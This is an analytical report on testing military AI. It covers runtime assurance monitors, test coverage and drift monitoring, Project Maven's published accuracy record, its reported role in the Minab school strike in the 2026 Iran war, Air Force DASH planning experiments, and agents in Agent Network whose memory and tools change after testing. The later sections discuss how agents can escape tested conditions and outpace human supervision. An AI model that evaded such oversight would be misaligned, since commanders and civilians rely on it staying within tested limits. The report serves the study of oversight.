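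Precision also falls when vehicles are rare, as with the radar warnings in the earlier example. If only ten scenes in 1,000 contain a vehicle, the stricter setting's precision drops from 62 to about 13 percent. The record should therefore give the rates of misses and false alarms in each condition, so that a unit can work out what precision to expect where it will operate.

### Keeping a system inside its envelope

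Users under pressure may forget a written limit, so engineers can build some limits into the machine, as with the X-62A's safety trips. The AI guidebook describes a general design for this, called runtime assurance. For each input, a decision module chooses between a learned model that performs well on average and a simpler, more dependable alternative. The module may check whether the input or output falls outside the range of the training data, or whether a tiny change to the input would change the output.

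For the vehicle detector, the decision module could compare the weather, terrain, camera angle and time with the test record. In snow, it would withhold the detector's "no vehicle" answers and send the images to an analyst.

Suppose 1,000 vehicles appear on a mission, 900 in tested clear conditions and 100 in snow. Without the module, the detector misses 45 in clear conditions and 70 in snow, for a total of 115. Now suppose the module recognises snow in 90 of the 100 cases and sends those to analysts, who find 80 percent of the vehicles. The analysts miss 18, and the detector misses seven of the ten that the module let through. Adding the 45 missed in clear conditions brings the total to 70. If tired or overloaded analysts found only 30 percent, the module would bring no benefit, because the detector also finds 30 percent in snow.

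Testers therefore have to test the whole arrangement. The AI guidebook calls for them to verify that the module can detect when the model is undependable, that it switches in time, and that the alternative can do the job. If the alternative is a person, as the Patriot crews in effect were, testers must also examine that person's attention, fatigue and response time.

The Military Aviation Authority (2025), Britain's military aviation regulator, also sees a need for safeguards in a system's design. It says that AI can create safety risks that are hard to quantify, and that it cannot yet prescribe how to resolve them without such safeguards, which it calls "architectural mitigation".

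Even a well-guarded envelope can go out of date. The enemy may paint its vehicles differently, or developers may update the model. The AI guidebook gives the example of a dirty camera lens, which could make a model less effective. Testers and users should therefore agree in advance on the level of performance at which they will intervene. The manual also calls for support for automatic alerts and for returning to an earlier version or a safer mode.

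Some monitoring, such as a check for new kinds of input, needs no correct answers, but to learn whether the detector still finds 95 percent of vehicles, somebody has to establish how many there were. Suppose analysts independently search enough images each month to find 100 vehicles and call for a new test if the detector missed ten or more. If the detector still finds 95 percent, they will call for an unnecessary test in about 3 percent of months. If it has dropped to 85 percent, they will call for a new test in about 19 months out of 20. A smaller audit would take less work but would miss more such drops.

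### Widening the envelope

Tate, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, proposes fielding the least risky functions first, under supervision. Units can then benefit from a system before testers have examined every use, and their experience can add to the evidence. The AI guidebook describes a similar idea in the CDAO frameworks and mentions releasing limited capabilities or starting with selected users.

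The vehicle detector might begin by marking images that analysts search in full anyway. A miss would do little harm, and the analysts' results would show where the detector had failed. If it met the standard over enough clear-weather images, the unit could use it to choose which of those images analysts look at first. The unit would need stronger evidence before letting analysts skip images that the detector had marked as empty. It would return to the supervised stage for each new location, type of weather or version of the model.

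This approach has two weaknesses. First, a unit that spends a year in clear desert will collect thousands of results there and none from snowy cities, so testers still have to stage the conditions that missions rarely encounter. Second, analysts who search every image themselves may become less careful once their job is to review what the detector selects. A good record at the first stage is evidence about the detector, but testers need another test of the team before they remove the full search.

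### Factors that nobody listed

These methods depend on testers listing the right factors. The detector's testers chose terrain, weather, angle and time. If the detector fails when soldiers cover vehicles with a certain net, the 36 cells will not reveal it. Learned models make the problem worse because they can rely on details that people would not consider, such as the patch of ground around each vehicle in the MSTAR radar images. The AI guidebook says that testers may struggle to identify the right factors when they cannot see how a model works.

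A short list of factors can also make a test look better. If the detector's testers had left out weather, there would have been only 16 possible pairs, and the same images would have contained 14 of them. Coverage would have risen from 76 to 88 percent because the testers had ignored the factor that mattered most. Adding camouflage, present or absent, would raise the number of pairs to 57, and if no vehicle in the existing images was camouflaged, coverage would fall to 67 percent. A coverage figure can't be interpreted without the list of factors, and a programme rewarded for high coverage has a reason to keep that list short.

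Besides working through the list, testers can look for failures in a random sample of images from real missions, which will contain unlisted factors about as often as those factors occur in use. If the detector finds all the vehicles in 300 independent trials chosen this way, its overall miss rate on such missions is probably below 1 percent, even counting misses from causes the testers had not thought of, such as nets.

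However, random samples contain few rare conditions, and an enemy who learns that nets work will use more of them. Testers can look for such weaknesses with adversarial searches and free-play exercises in which opponents try whatever they like. They can also examine which parts of an image influence the model's answer. When any of these methods exposes a new factor, testers add it to the list and mark the cells that earlier tests never covered. The manual supports this practice, since testers must document unexpected outcomes and the independent test set is expected to grow.

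These methods reduce the number of unlisted factors, but nobody can show that none remain. The detector's record gives a commander evidence of how it performs in clear weather and a reason to distrust it in snow. The record cannot give the same assurance about how the detector will perform against an enemy who has had time to study it. The commander should plan for more untested conditions than the record lists.

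## Maven's known weak spots and its use in the Iran war

Journalists have pieced together part of a test record for Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, showing how well its software recognised objects in pictures and where it did badly. By the time the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven had grown into a platform that gathers intelligence and proposes targets. On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a school. Officials describe a kind of mistake that no picture-recognition score could have revealed.

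### From drone video to a targeting platform

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 because it was filming more drone video than its analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses one case in which five people stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, has written a history of the programme. At first, Maven was only an image recogniser that marked people and vehicles, so it could fail on unfamiliar images, as General Simpson's program did.

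Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran Maven until late 2021, also wanted a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot and get the coordinates for an attack. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the map, which became the Maven Smart System. The system now receives about 179 data feeds, including intercepted signals and approved public sources.

The recogniser and the platform can fail separately. For example, the recogniser can miss a tank in snow, and the platform can propose a building as a target because a ten-year-old record lists it as a barracks. A better recogniser would not prevent the second mistake, because the error is in the record.

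The platform now also uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Manson says that the language models speed up the steps leading to a decision, while computer vision finds objects in images. "Suggesting a target" could mean discovering an unknown missile launcher or moving a known site from an old list to today's, and these tasks need different tests.

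Soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform with technology companies in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, according to CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a Georgetown University study. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early trial by the corps at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in 2020. An AI program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

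The trial tested the software together with its users, as official guidance now recommends. But a disused tank on an Army post is an easy target to approve, because nobody has to check whether civilians have moved in. CSET left out details of the system because it is in operational use, so outsiders can't tell whether later exercises included harder cases.

### What the accuracy figures cover

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts that special operators in Somalia received Maven's first recogniser in late 2017, found it useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped make it useful at times. During one raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

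The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon test data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Military Times reports that Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software had been trained mainly on images of deserts.

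These figures do not show how accurate Maven is today, because they are more than two years old and developers have since retrained the software. Military Times also does not specify whether the 60 percent is the share of objects that Maven found or the share of its labels that were right. The overall figure also depends on how many test images came from bad weather, a problem with averages seen earlier in the vehicle detector's record.

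Manson describes two failures in an interview with The Wire China. When the military took software that had become good enough in the desert to the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different, accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, the software could not recognise objects in snow or tell intact tanks from those with their turrets blown off. After the military collected new satellite images and had its suppliers retrain the software, scores that had fallen to between 10 and 30 percent began to recover.

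The newest findings concern ships. In 2023, Maven's team began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the software could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson says that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want, and that a drop of sea spray on a boat's only camera can interrupt tracking.

Sorted by condition, the published findings make a rough test record:

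| Condition | Reported result | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Desert | "Good enough", no figure | Probably good enough |
| Bad weather or poor visibility (2024 data) | Below 30% | Not good enough |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | Not good enough |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% | Not good enough |
| Ukraine, after retraining | Higher, no figure | Cannot judge |
| Chinese warships | Successful demonstration, continuing problems | Cannot judge |
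| Iran | No public figure | Unknown |

Iran has deserts, snowy mountains and large cities, so a user who had seen this table would expect the recogniser to do much better in some parts of the country than in others. It is unclear how many users had seen a table like it. Maven's developers knew the weak spots because they had to repair them, and soldiers supporting Ukraine discovered some of them during that war. The public accounts do not show whether Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, gave its staff a list of conditions in which the software did badly.

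Many of Maven's users in 2026 were also new to it. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said in September that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At least half had therefore joined within nine months. Like the Patriot crews of 2003, they depended on other people to pass on what testers had learned. Outsiders have even less information, because Maven's budget is classified and the programme has for years been exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

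Comparing Maven with human analysts also needs care. Maven's team had no human baseline at first, and its members argued that software and analysts do different jobs, since software can search areas far too large for people and leave them to check what it finds. For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 satellite images show a tank. An analyst who can study 100 images a day would look at about 150 in a day and a half and probably find one tank.

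Now suppose software scans all 10,000 images, finds 60 of the tanks and wrongly marks 1 percent of the empty images. The analyst then has 159 marked images to check, which takes just over a day and a half. At 84 percent, the analyst would confirm about 50 of the 60 tanks. The software is therefore very useful for searching, although it is less accurate than the analyst. But 99 of its 159 marks are wrong, so anyone who fired at every mark would usually hit something other than a tank.

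### A thousand targets in a day

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports 13,500 strikes, almost all of them supported by Maven. Counts of strikes and targets can differ, since one target may need several strikes.

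The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds, but officers may have had longer to consider each one. In a July letter to the defense secretary, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) referred to "preselected lists of targets" for the initial strikes, so staff could have reviewed many of them beforehand. Moving targets, such as missile launchers, would have left much less time.

Even with advance lists, faster software puts pressure on the people who check its output. GZERO Media (2026) cites Manson's reporting that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. If a person needs an hour to check each target, checking 1,000 targets takes 125 people an eight-hour shift. At 5,000 targets, the same people have 12 minutes for each. Manson says the military's ability to cross-check is eroding.

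One officer in Manson's book describes agreeing with the software in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Such speed can be reasonable if tests have shown the software is very accurate in those conditions, or if a glance is enough to spot its mistakes. Otherwise, the officer is much like a Patriot operator who approves every recommendation.

The number of targets struck does not show how many were legitimate or correctly identified. An error rate of 1 percent across 13,000 targets would mean 130 mistakes, and a rate of 0.1 percent would mean 13. Independent analysts could estimate the actual rate by examining a random sample of the struck targets.

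Larry Lewis, who founded a centre for military AI at the Center for Naval Analyses and has advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that he worried more about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards than about whether a human or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

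### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported that it had killed 157 people, 123 of them children. The mission found reasonable grounds to classify the strike as the war crime of attacking a civilian site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher, including Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, published by CNN in July.

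The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but a wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Satellite images from December 2025 showed people playing in the schoolyard, according to a summary of CNN's reporting by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Yuan, 2026).

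American target records still described the site as military. In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed that it had changed and flagged this in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

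Repeated reviews give little protection if they all rely on the same source. Suppose three people separately inspect new images of a site, and each has a 10 percent chance of missing a change. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it once in 1,000 times. But they will miss it every time if they only read the same outdated entry. Israeli forces might have provided an independent check, but two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that nobody had cross-checked this target with them.

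According to Yuan's summary, the military's MIDB and MARS systems both displayed warnings that staff had to update information on Iranian targets before using it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency". Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts first updated the records of things that could threaten American forces directly, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many records of lower-priority sites were still out of date when the war began.

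If the sources are right, commanders had explicit evidence against relying on the records as they stood. But the warning may not have helped them find the worst records. If it applied to most Iranian targets, they couldn't have told from it that the school's record was more dangerous than the others. Staff could have compared each site with recent images, but that would have taken time that commanders were trying to save.

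### What the unpublished review reportedly found

In September 2026, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes, they said Maven included the school site among its recommendations for the first day because military records still labelled it a Revolutionary Guard facility. Some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars.

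*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, summarizes Bloomberg's report more fully. Some of the staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

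If both accounts are accurate, some users relied on Maven for a check that its maker did not consider part of its function. Their trust in that check was blind, even if the recogniser had scored well in tests. They may have seen the platform combine many sources correctly and assumed that it also checked them for contradictions.

The review also reportedly found that the military had cut the staff who might have caught the mistake. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm cut by about 90 percent, leaving fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm assessed the site before the strike. These staff were separate from the weapons testers the Pentagon also cut.

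This account relies on anonymous sources, and the newsletter's headline overstates the evidence. The Pentagon has not published a finding that blames AI, and its spokesperson told Bloomberg that the investigation was continuing. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common human mistake in wartime. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. EconoTimes notes that this was his own assessment.

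Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. Target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, is optional under American doctrine. A former senior intelligence official said skipping it for the first strikes of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted them in this way.

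Petraeus's view is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because a person may have approved the strike and still relied too much on Maven. The error could also have happened without Maven, since the site had been in the database for more than ten years and officers working from a printed list could have chosen it. But Maven may have made the error more likely by leaving people less time to notice it, or by leading them to think the software had already checked the site. To tell these possibilities apart, investigators would need to know what Maven displayed, whether the old-data warning appeared there, and how long anyone examined the record.

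The Pentagon has some of this evidence. Officials gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted an initial report in April. Central Command then kept the report. One of Cohen's sources said Central Command had "locked down" information from interviews that might have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. By early July, leaders had also not ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts study all the relevant intelligence about a strike. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay reflected failures going back years. O'Connor reports that the findings were still unpublished as of 26 November.

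### Testing for an out-of-date record

A standard test of the recogniser would not have exposed this problem, because even a perfect score would not show how the platform handles a record that was accurate in 2012 but out of date by 2017. No public account suggests that Maven's image software examined the school and mistook it for a naval building.

Testers could examine the platform by planting faulty records in an exercise. One record might have an old date and describe a building that has clearly changed in newer images. Another might have a correction stored in a separate database, like the analyst's note from 2019. A third might look current but give the wrong coordinates. The testers would mix these with sound records and ask the intended users to prepare a strike list at wartime speed.

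For each faulty record, testers would note whether the platform flagged it, whether a person noticed the problem, and whether the site reached the final list. If the platform flags a record and the officer approves it anyway, the display, the training or the command's priorities may need to change. If the platform doesn't flag it and the officer takes that as approval, the officer has misunderstood what the platform does. If neither the platform nor the officer has access to the correction, the databases need to be connected.

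The simplest safeguard would be an age limit on verifications, which would not need AI. If a record's last verification was older than the limit, the platform could block it from the strike list until a named person recorded a new check. If each check took half an hour, 1,000 records would need 500 hours of work, or about 63 people for one eight-hour shift. That is a lot of staff time on the eve of a war, and commanders would want a way to override the block for urgent threats, but a fixed site such as the building in Minab could usually wait.

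A record's date alone is a crude guide to its accuracy, since many old records are still accurate and a recent one may contain an old mistake. A useful test would include records that someone "updated" without looking at new images.

### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military also added more public information and strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before strikes. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own. Maven also cannot correct mistakes in the official databases.

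The platform now performs something like the check that some users reportedly assumed it already did. The public accounts include no test results for this function, and it could give users a new reason to look less carefully. Suppose 20 of 1,000 records describe buildings that have become civilian, and staff who check every record catch half of them. Ten bad records will reach the strike list. If an automated check catches 16 of the 20 and staff still examine the rest, catching half of the remaining four, only two will reach the list.

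If staff stop examining unflagged records, four bad records will get through, which is still better than ten. But the automated check may do worse in a region with few recent images or little public information. If it catches only eight of the 20 bad records there and nobody examines the rest, 12 will reach the list, more than without the check. Testers need to measure the check separately in such regions, with and without the staff who are supposed to back it up.

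### Whether Maven has reduced harm to civilians

Maven's supporters argue that people make terrible targeting mistakes without AI. In August 2021, an American drone strike that did not involve Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. One member of the Maven team later argued that the civilians would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack by American forces in 2011, told Manson that "[a]n algorithm would never have taken that shot".

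These claims are plausible but hard to test, because nobody ran the software on those occasions. Seeing more people in a video helps only if somebody has time to consider who they are. The evidence that Maven helps forces find targets is stronger. In 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps used it to pass the locations of possible Russian targets to Ukraine, up to 267 in a day. Supporters add that an opponent such as China will use these tools whether or not the United States does. That is an argument for a fast system, and it also gives commanders a strong reason to know where the system fails.

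In November 2026, Airwars, a group that investigates civilian casualties, published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of Maven's early years, with the news site The Intercept. It examines the arrival of Maven's software in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces. It concludes that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI and finds no evidence that the software reduced it.

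Showing that Maven caused the increase is much harder. The military has not disclosed which strikes used the software, so researchers cannot compare them with similar strikes that did not. The special operators in Somalia disconnected the first version, so its presence at a base does not prove that anyone was using it. In March 2017, months before Maven arrived, President Trump had also loosened the rules for American strikes in Somalia. A rise in civilian harm could therefore have come from the new rules, more strikes, the software or some combination. Still, the study casts doubt on the claim that the early deployments prove AI protects civilians.

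Shabibi also describes a case in which the software's role is clearer. In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, said he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and he lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

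Maven's detection in Barisha would count as a success on an image test, since there was a vehicle. If Barakat's account is right, the error was treating the people inside as a threat. Higher recognition accuracy would have made the software more likely to find the vehicle, but it wouldn't have helped anyone work out who they were.

Lewis told O'Connor that military AI tools lack features to prevent civilian harm because militaries rarely ask for them. If they did ask, testers could measure how often the software and its users correctly identify people and places they should not attack. The accuracy figures Bloomberg published in 2024 measured a different skill, how often Maven identified objects correctly.

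## AI planning aids and agents that do not stay as tested

Once a commander has a target, the staff must then decide which aircraft will attack it, with what weapon, by what route and with whose support. Planners call a complete answer a course of action. In 2025, the US Air Force tested whether AI could help battle managers, who direct air operations from a control post, produce courses of action faster. It ran three experiments in Las Vegas, in a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Staffs used generative AI in the Iran war a few months later, largely out of public view, but the Air Force published some of DASH's error figures.

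### Fast plans, some of them wrong

Software developers had two weeks or less to build the tools for each experiment. In the first, a mixed American and Canadian staff worked through one combat scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The staff made decisions seven times as fast with the tools, and an Air Force colonel said machine errors were "on par with human error". But everyone used the AI second, so practice may explain some of the gain in speed. Giving half of the participants the AI first would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the AI.

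The second experiment, in the summer of 2025, covered a narrower job, choosing the best available weapon for a given target. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind DASH, told reporters that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the software at 400 times as fast per course of action. But some of its plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example that the software might choose a weapon with an infrared seeker in cloudy weather. The seeker homes in on heat, and cloud blocks much of that heat, so it may never find the target.

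The Air Force's own account is more favorable. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official release, Henley reports that the software was as accurate as people. He also reports that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. Claude and Henley can both be right, because the human staff also made mistakes, but the release doesn't give their error rate. The 90 percent figure is a forecast, and testers would need to run the corrected tool on new problems to check it.

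At this speed, even a modest error rate produces many bad plans. Two of the companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, about 90 of the 300 would be wrong, and an officer would need five hours to check all 300 at a minute each. In practice the officer would look only at the few the tool ranked highest, so testers should measure how many of those are wrong.

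The third experiment, in September 2025, seems to suggest the opposite. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for human staff. The machines took less than a minute, while the staff took about 19 minutes. Organisers saw no hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models sometimes produce.

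Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, listed many caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately stressed the staff and gave them an hour to solve unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the software retained but people forgot under pressure. The company behind the 97 percent figure had also cleaned up all the data and text for its tool beforehand. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for producing an executable plan.

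The 97 percent is also the score of the best of several tools, and the published accounts omit the other tools' scores and the number of plans the judges assessed. If the judges accepted 32 of 33 plans, the true rate could be anywhere from about 84 to 99.9 percent. The accounts don't give a score for people and tools working together either. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, predicted in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* (2026) that such teams would outperform any person or machine alone. She may be right, but if 97 percent of the plans are already valid, staff who edit them could easily make some worse.

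The third experiment did not show that developers had fixed the problem with clouds. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The tools also had a different job from the one in the summer. A test record would still list choosing infrared weapons in cloudy weather among the conditions where the software had done badly, whatever its later average.

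### Errors that look like good plans

The infrared plan is hard to reject because the aircraft can reach the target, the weapon can destroy it, and the fuel and timing add up. To see the problem, an officer has to remember how that seeker works, check that against the forecast over the target at the planned hour, and then do the same for nine other plans. Rejecting a proposal to attack with an aircraft that is under repair would take much less thought. Subtle errors also take more expertise to correct, as Breaking Defense points out.

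People often use the tool because they lack expertise. The airman who had never worked with electronic warfare had the most to gain from software that could plan it, but was poorly equipped to check its plans. Checking a plan is usually easier than writing one, so the staff's 48 percent score doesn't mean they would miss half of the machine's errors. But the published accounts give no figure for how many they caught.

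A more accurate tool can leave its users with more bad plans. Suppose tool A writes 100 plans, of which 30 are obviously wrong, and staff catch 27 of those. Tool B also writes 100 plans and only ten are wrong, but those ten look right and staff catch three. Staff miss three bad plans from tool A and seven from tool B. Tool B is safer only if staff catch more than seven of its ten bad plans.

One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, began the third experiment sceptical and came to trust the software more because some of its plans were "about 80% solutions" that crews could build on. It is reasonable to treat such plans as a starting point, but two weeks on one set of problems is little basis for trusting the tool on others. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-management programmes, would begin with narrow uses in which people already have "a fairly good intuition"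 of what the answer should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. That would make errors easier to spot, but it would exclude the unfamiliar problems on which the best tool outperformed people by the most.

### Chaining tools together

In May 2026, the Air Force connected three kinds of tool in one experiment. The first suggested what could be done about a target, the second matched weapons to it, and the third wrote courses of action. A program called an orchestrator passed the results along. An air battle manager said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now do five or six. Henley's official account, *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, gives no error rates, and analysts were still working on the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026)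 appeared.

If a chain has three tools that are each right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the chain is right only 73 percent of the time. It could do better if a later tool corrects an earlier mistake, or worse if tools that work well alone misinterpret one another's output. Testers have to run the whole chain to measure how often it is right.

Ohlund praised the "plug-and-play" design, which lets the government replace one company's tool with another's. With three suppliers for each of the three functions, there would be 27 possible chains, and a good result for one is weak evidence about the other 26. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that a later round of DASH used software to assess each trial in real time. Such software could make retesting a chain after a swap much easier, as long as somebody also judges whether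 the plans were right.

### Agent Network and its promise of testing

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own sources and tools. On 25 June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, whose agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds". Its contractors include Palantir, which also built Maven's map, and Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating agents. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding but does not describe the tests. The Pentagon's 2024 manual on operational testing offers little guidance here, since it excluded generative AI when it was issued.

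Officials stress that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself. Still, a commander can choose only from the options on the screen, and the agents affect those options by where they search and what they leave out. A good way to test this would be to plant important developments in the data and count how many the agents fail to report.

Agents are also spreading beyond this programme because Pentagon offices can now build their own. A defence intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and governing them all will be nearly impossible (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026).

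In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) extracted 240 test practices from 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones. They identified eight assumptions about the system being tested that underlie these practices, and argue that agents weaken all of them.

| What testers assume | How an agent weakens it |
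|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes that a few samples can represent | Two similar-looking actions can have very different consequences |
| Testers can list the inputs in advance | The agent decides what to look up as it works |
| The connected tools and systems stay the same | New tools, data sources and helper agents can join after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | A small early difference changes every later step |
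| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent changes its priorities and may misread the commander's intent |
| Parts that work separately will work together | Helper agents can give sound answers that contradict one another |
| A person can supervise and step in | Recommendations arrive faster than people can examine them |

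To illustrate the first row, Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes moving two units. One is a maintenance unit changing support areas. The other is protecting the main attack force, and moving it would leave that force exposed an hour before its attack. A tester who filed both moves under "reassign a unit" and sampled only one could easily miss the dangerous one.

### Why the argument is the weak part

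In the assurance cases that Tate recommends, an argument connects the test evidence to a claim about the fielded system. For an ordinary program that tracks ships by radar, the claim might be that it will place at least 95 percent of ships within one nautical mile of their true position. The evidence is that it did so for 980 of 1,000 ships in sea trials. The argument is that the fleet runs the same version of the program, with the same radars, in similar waters. An inspector can check each of those statements.

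Suppose that an agent, rather than the program, had earned the same score in the same trials. Two months later it has built up a memory of past contacts, it gives priority to different sources, and somebody has connected it to an ally's database. The claim hasn't changed and the result of 980 ships is still true, but the inspector can no longer say that the fleet is using the system that testers examined. Richard and colleagues therefore locate the weakness in the argument that links the test results to the claim, because a programme can complete every required test and still have no good reason to think that the results apply.

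The Air Force's target recogniser ran the same program while the images changed. An agent's program can also change, and users may not notice.

### One planning agent, a month after its test

In one of the review's five command scenarios, a headquarters gives an agent a campaign objective. The agent drafts courses of action over a long planning period, remembers its earlier drafts and shifts its priorities as the enemy moves or the weather changes. It delegates the modeling of supplies, strikes and intelligence collection to three helper agents, then combines their results.

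The numbers and incidents that follow are invented. Testers give the agent 200 planning problems. Each time, it starts with an empty memory and the same five data sources and three helpers. Experts accept 180 of the plans, or 90 percent, and the headquarters starts using the agent.

In the first week, the agent reads a report of a damaged bridge and stores the conclusion that the northern route is closed. Engineers repair the bridge, but the stored conclusion remains and the agent keeps planning around it. An officer who comes on shift sees the route listed as closed, with no sign that this was inferred from one old report. Richard and colleagues describe the same danger in a naval scenario, where an agent passes its inferences to the next watch mixed with real observations. The version number is unchanged, so nothing prompts a new test. The 200 trials could not have exposed the fault because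 the agent began each one with an empty memory. Wiping the memory every morning would restore the tested condition but would also erase the planning history that made the agent useful.

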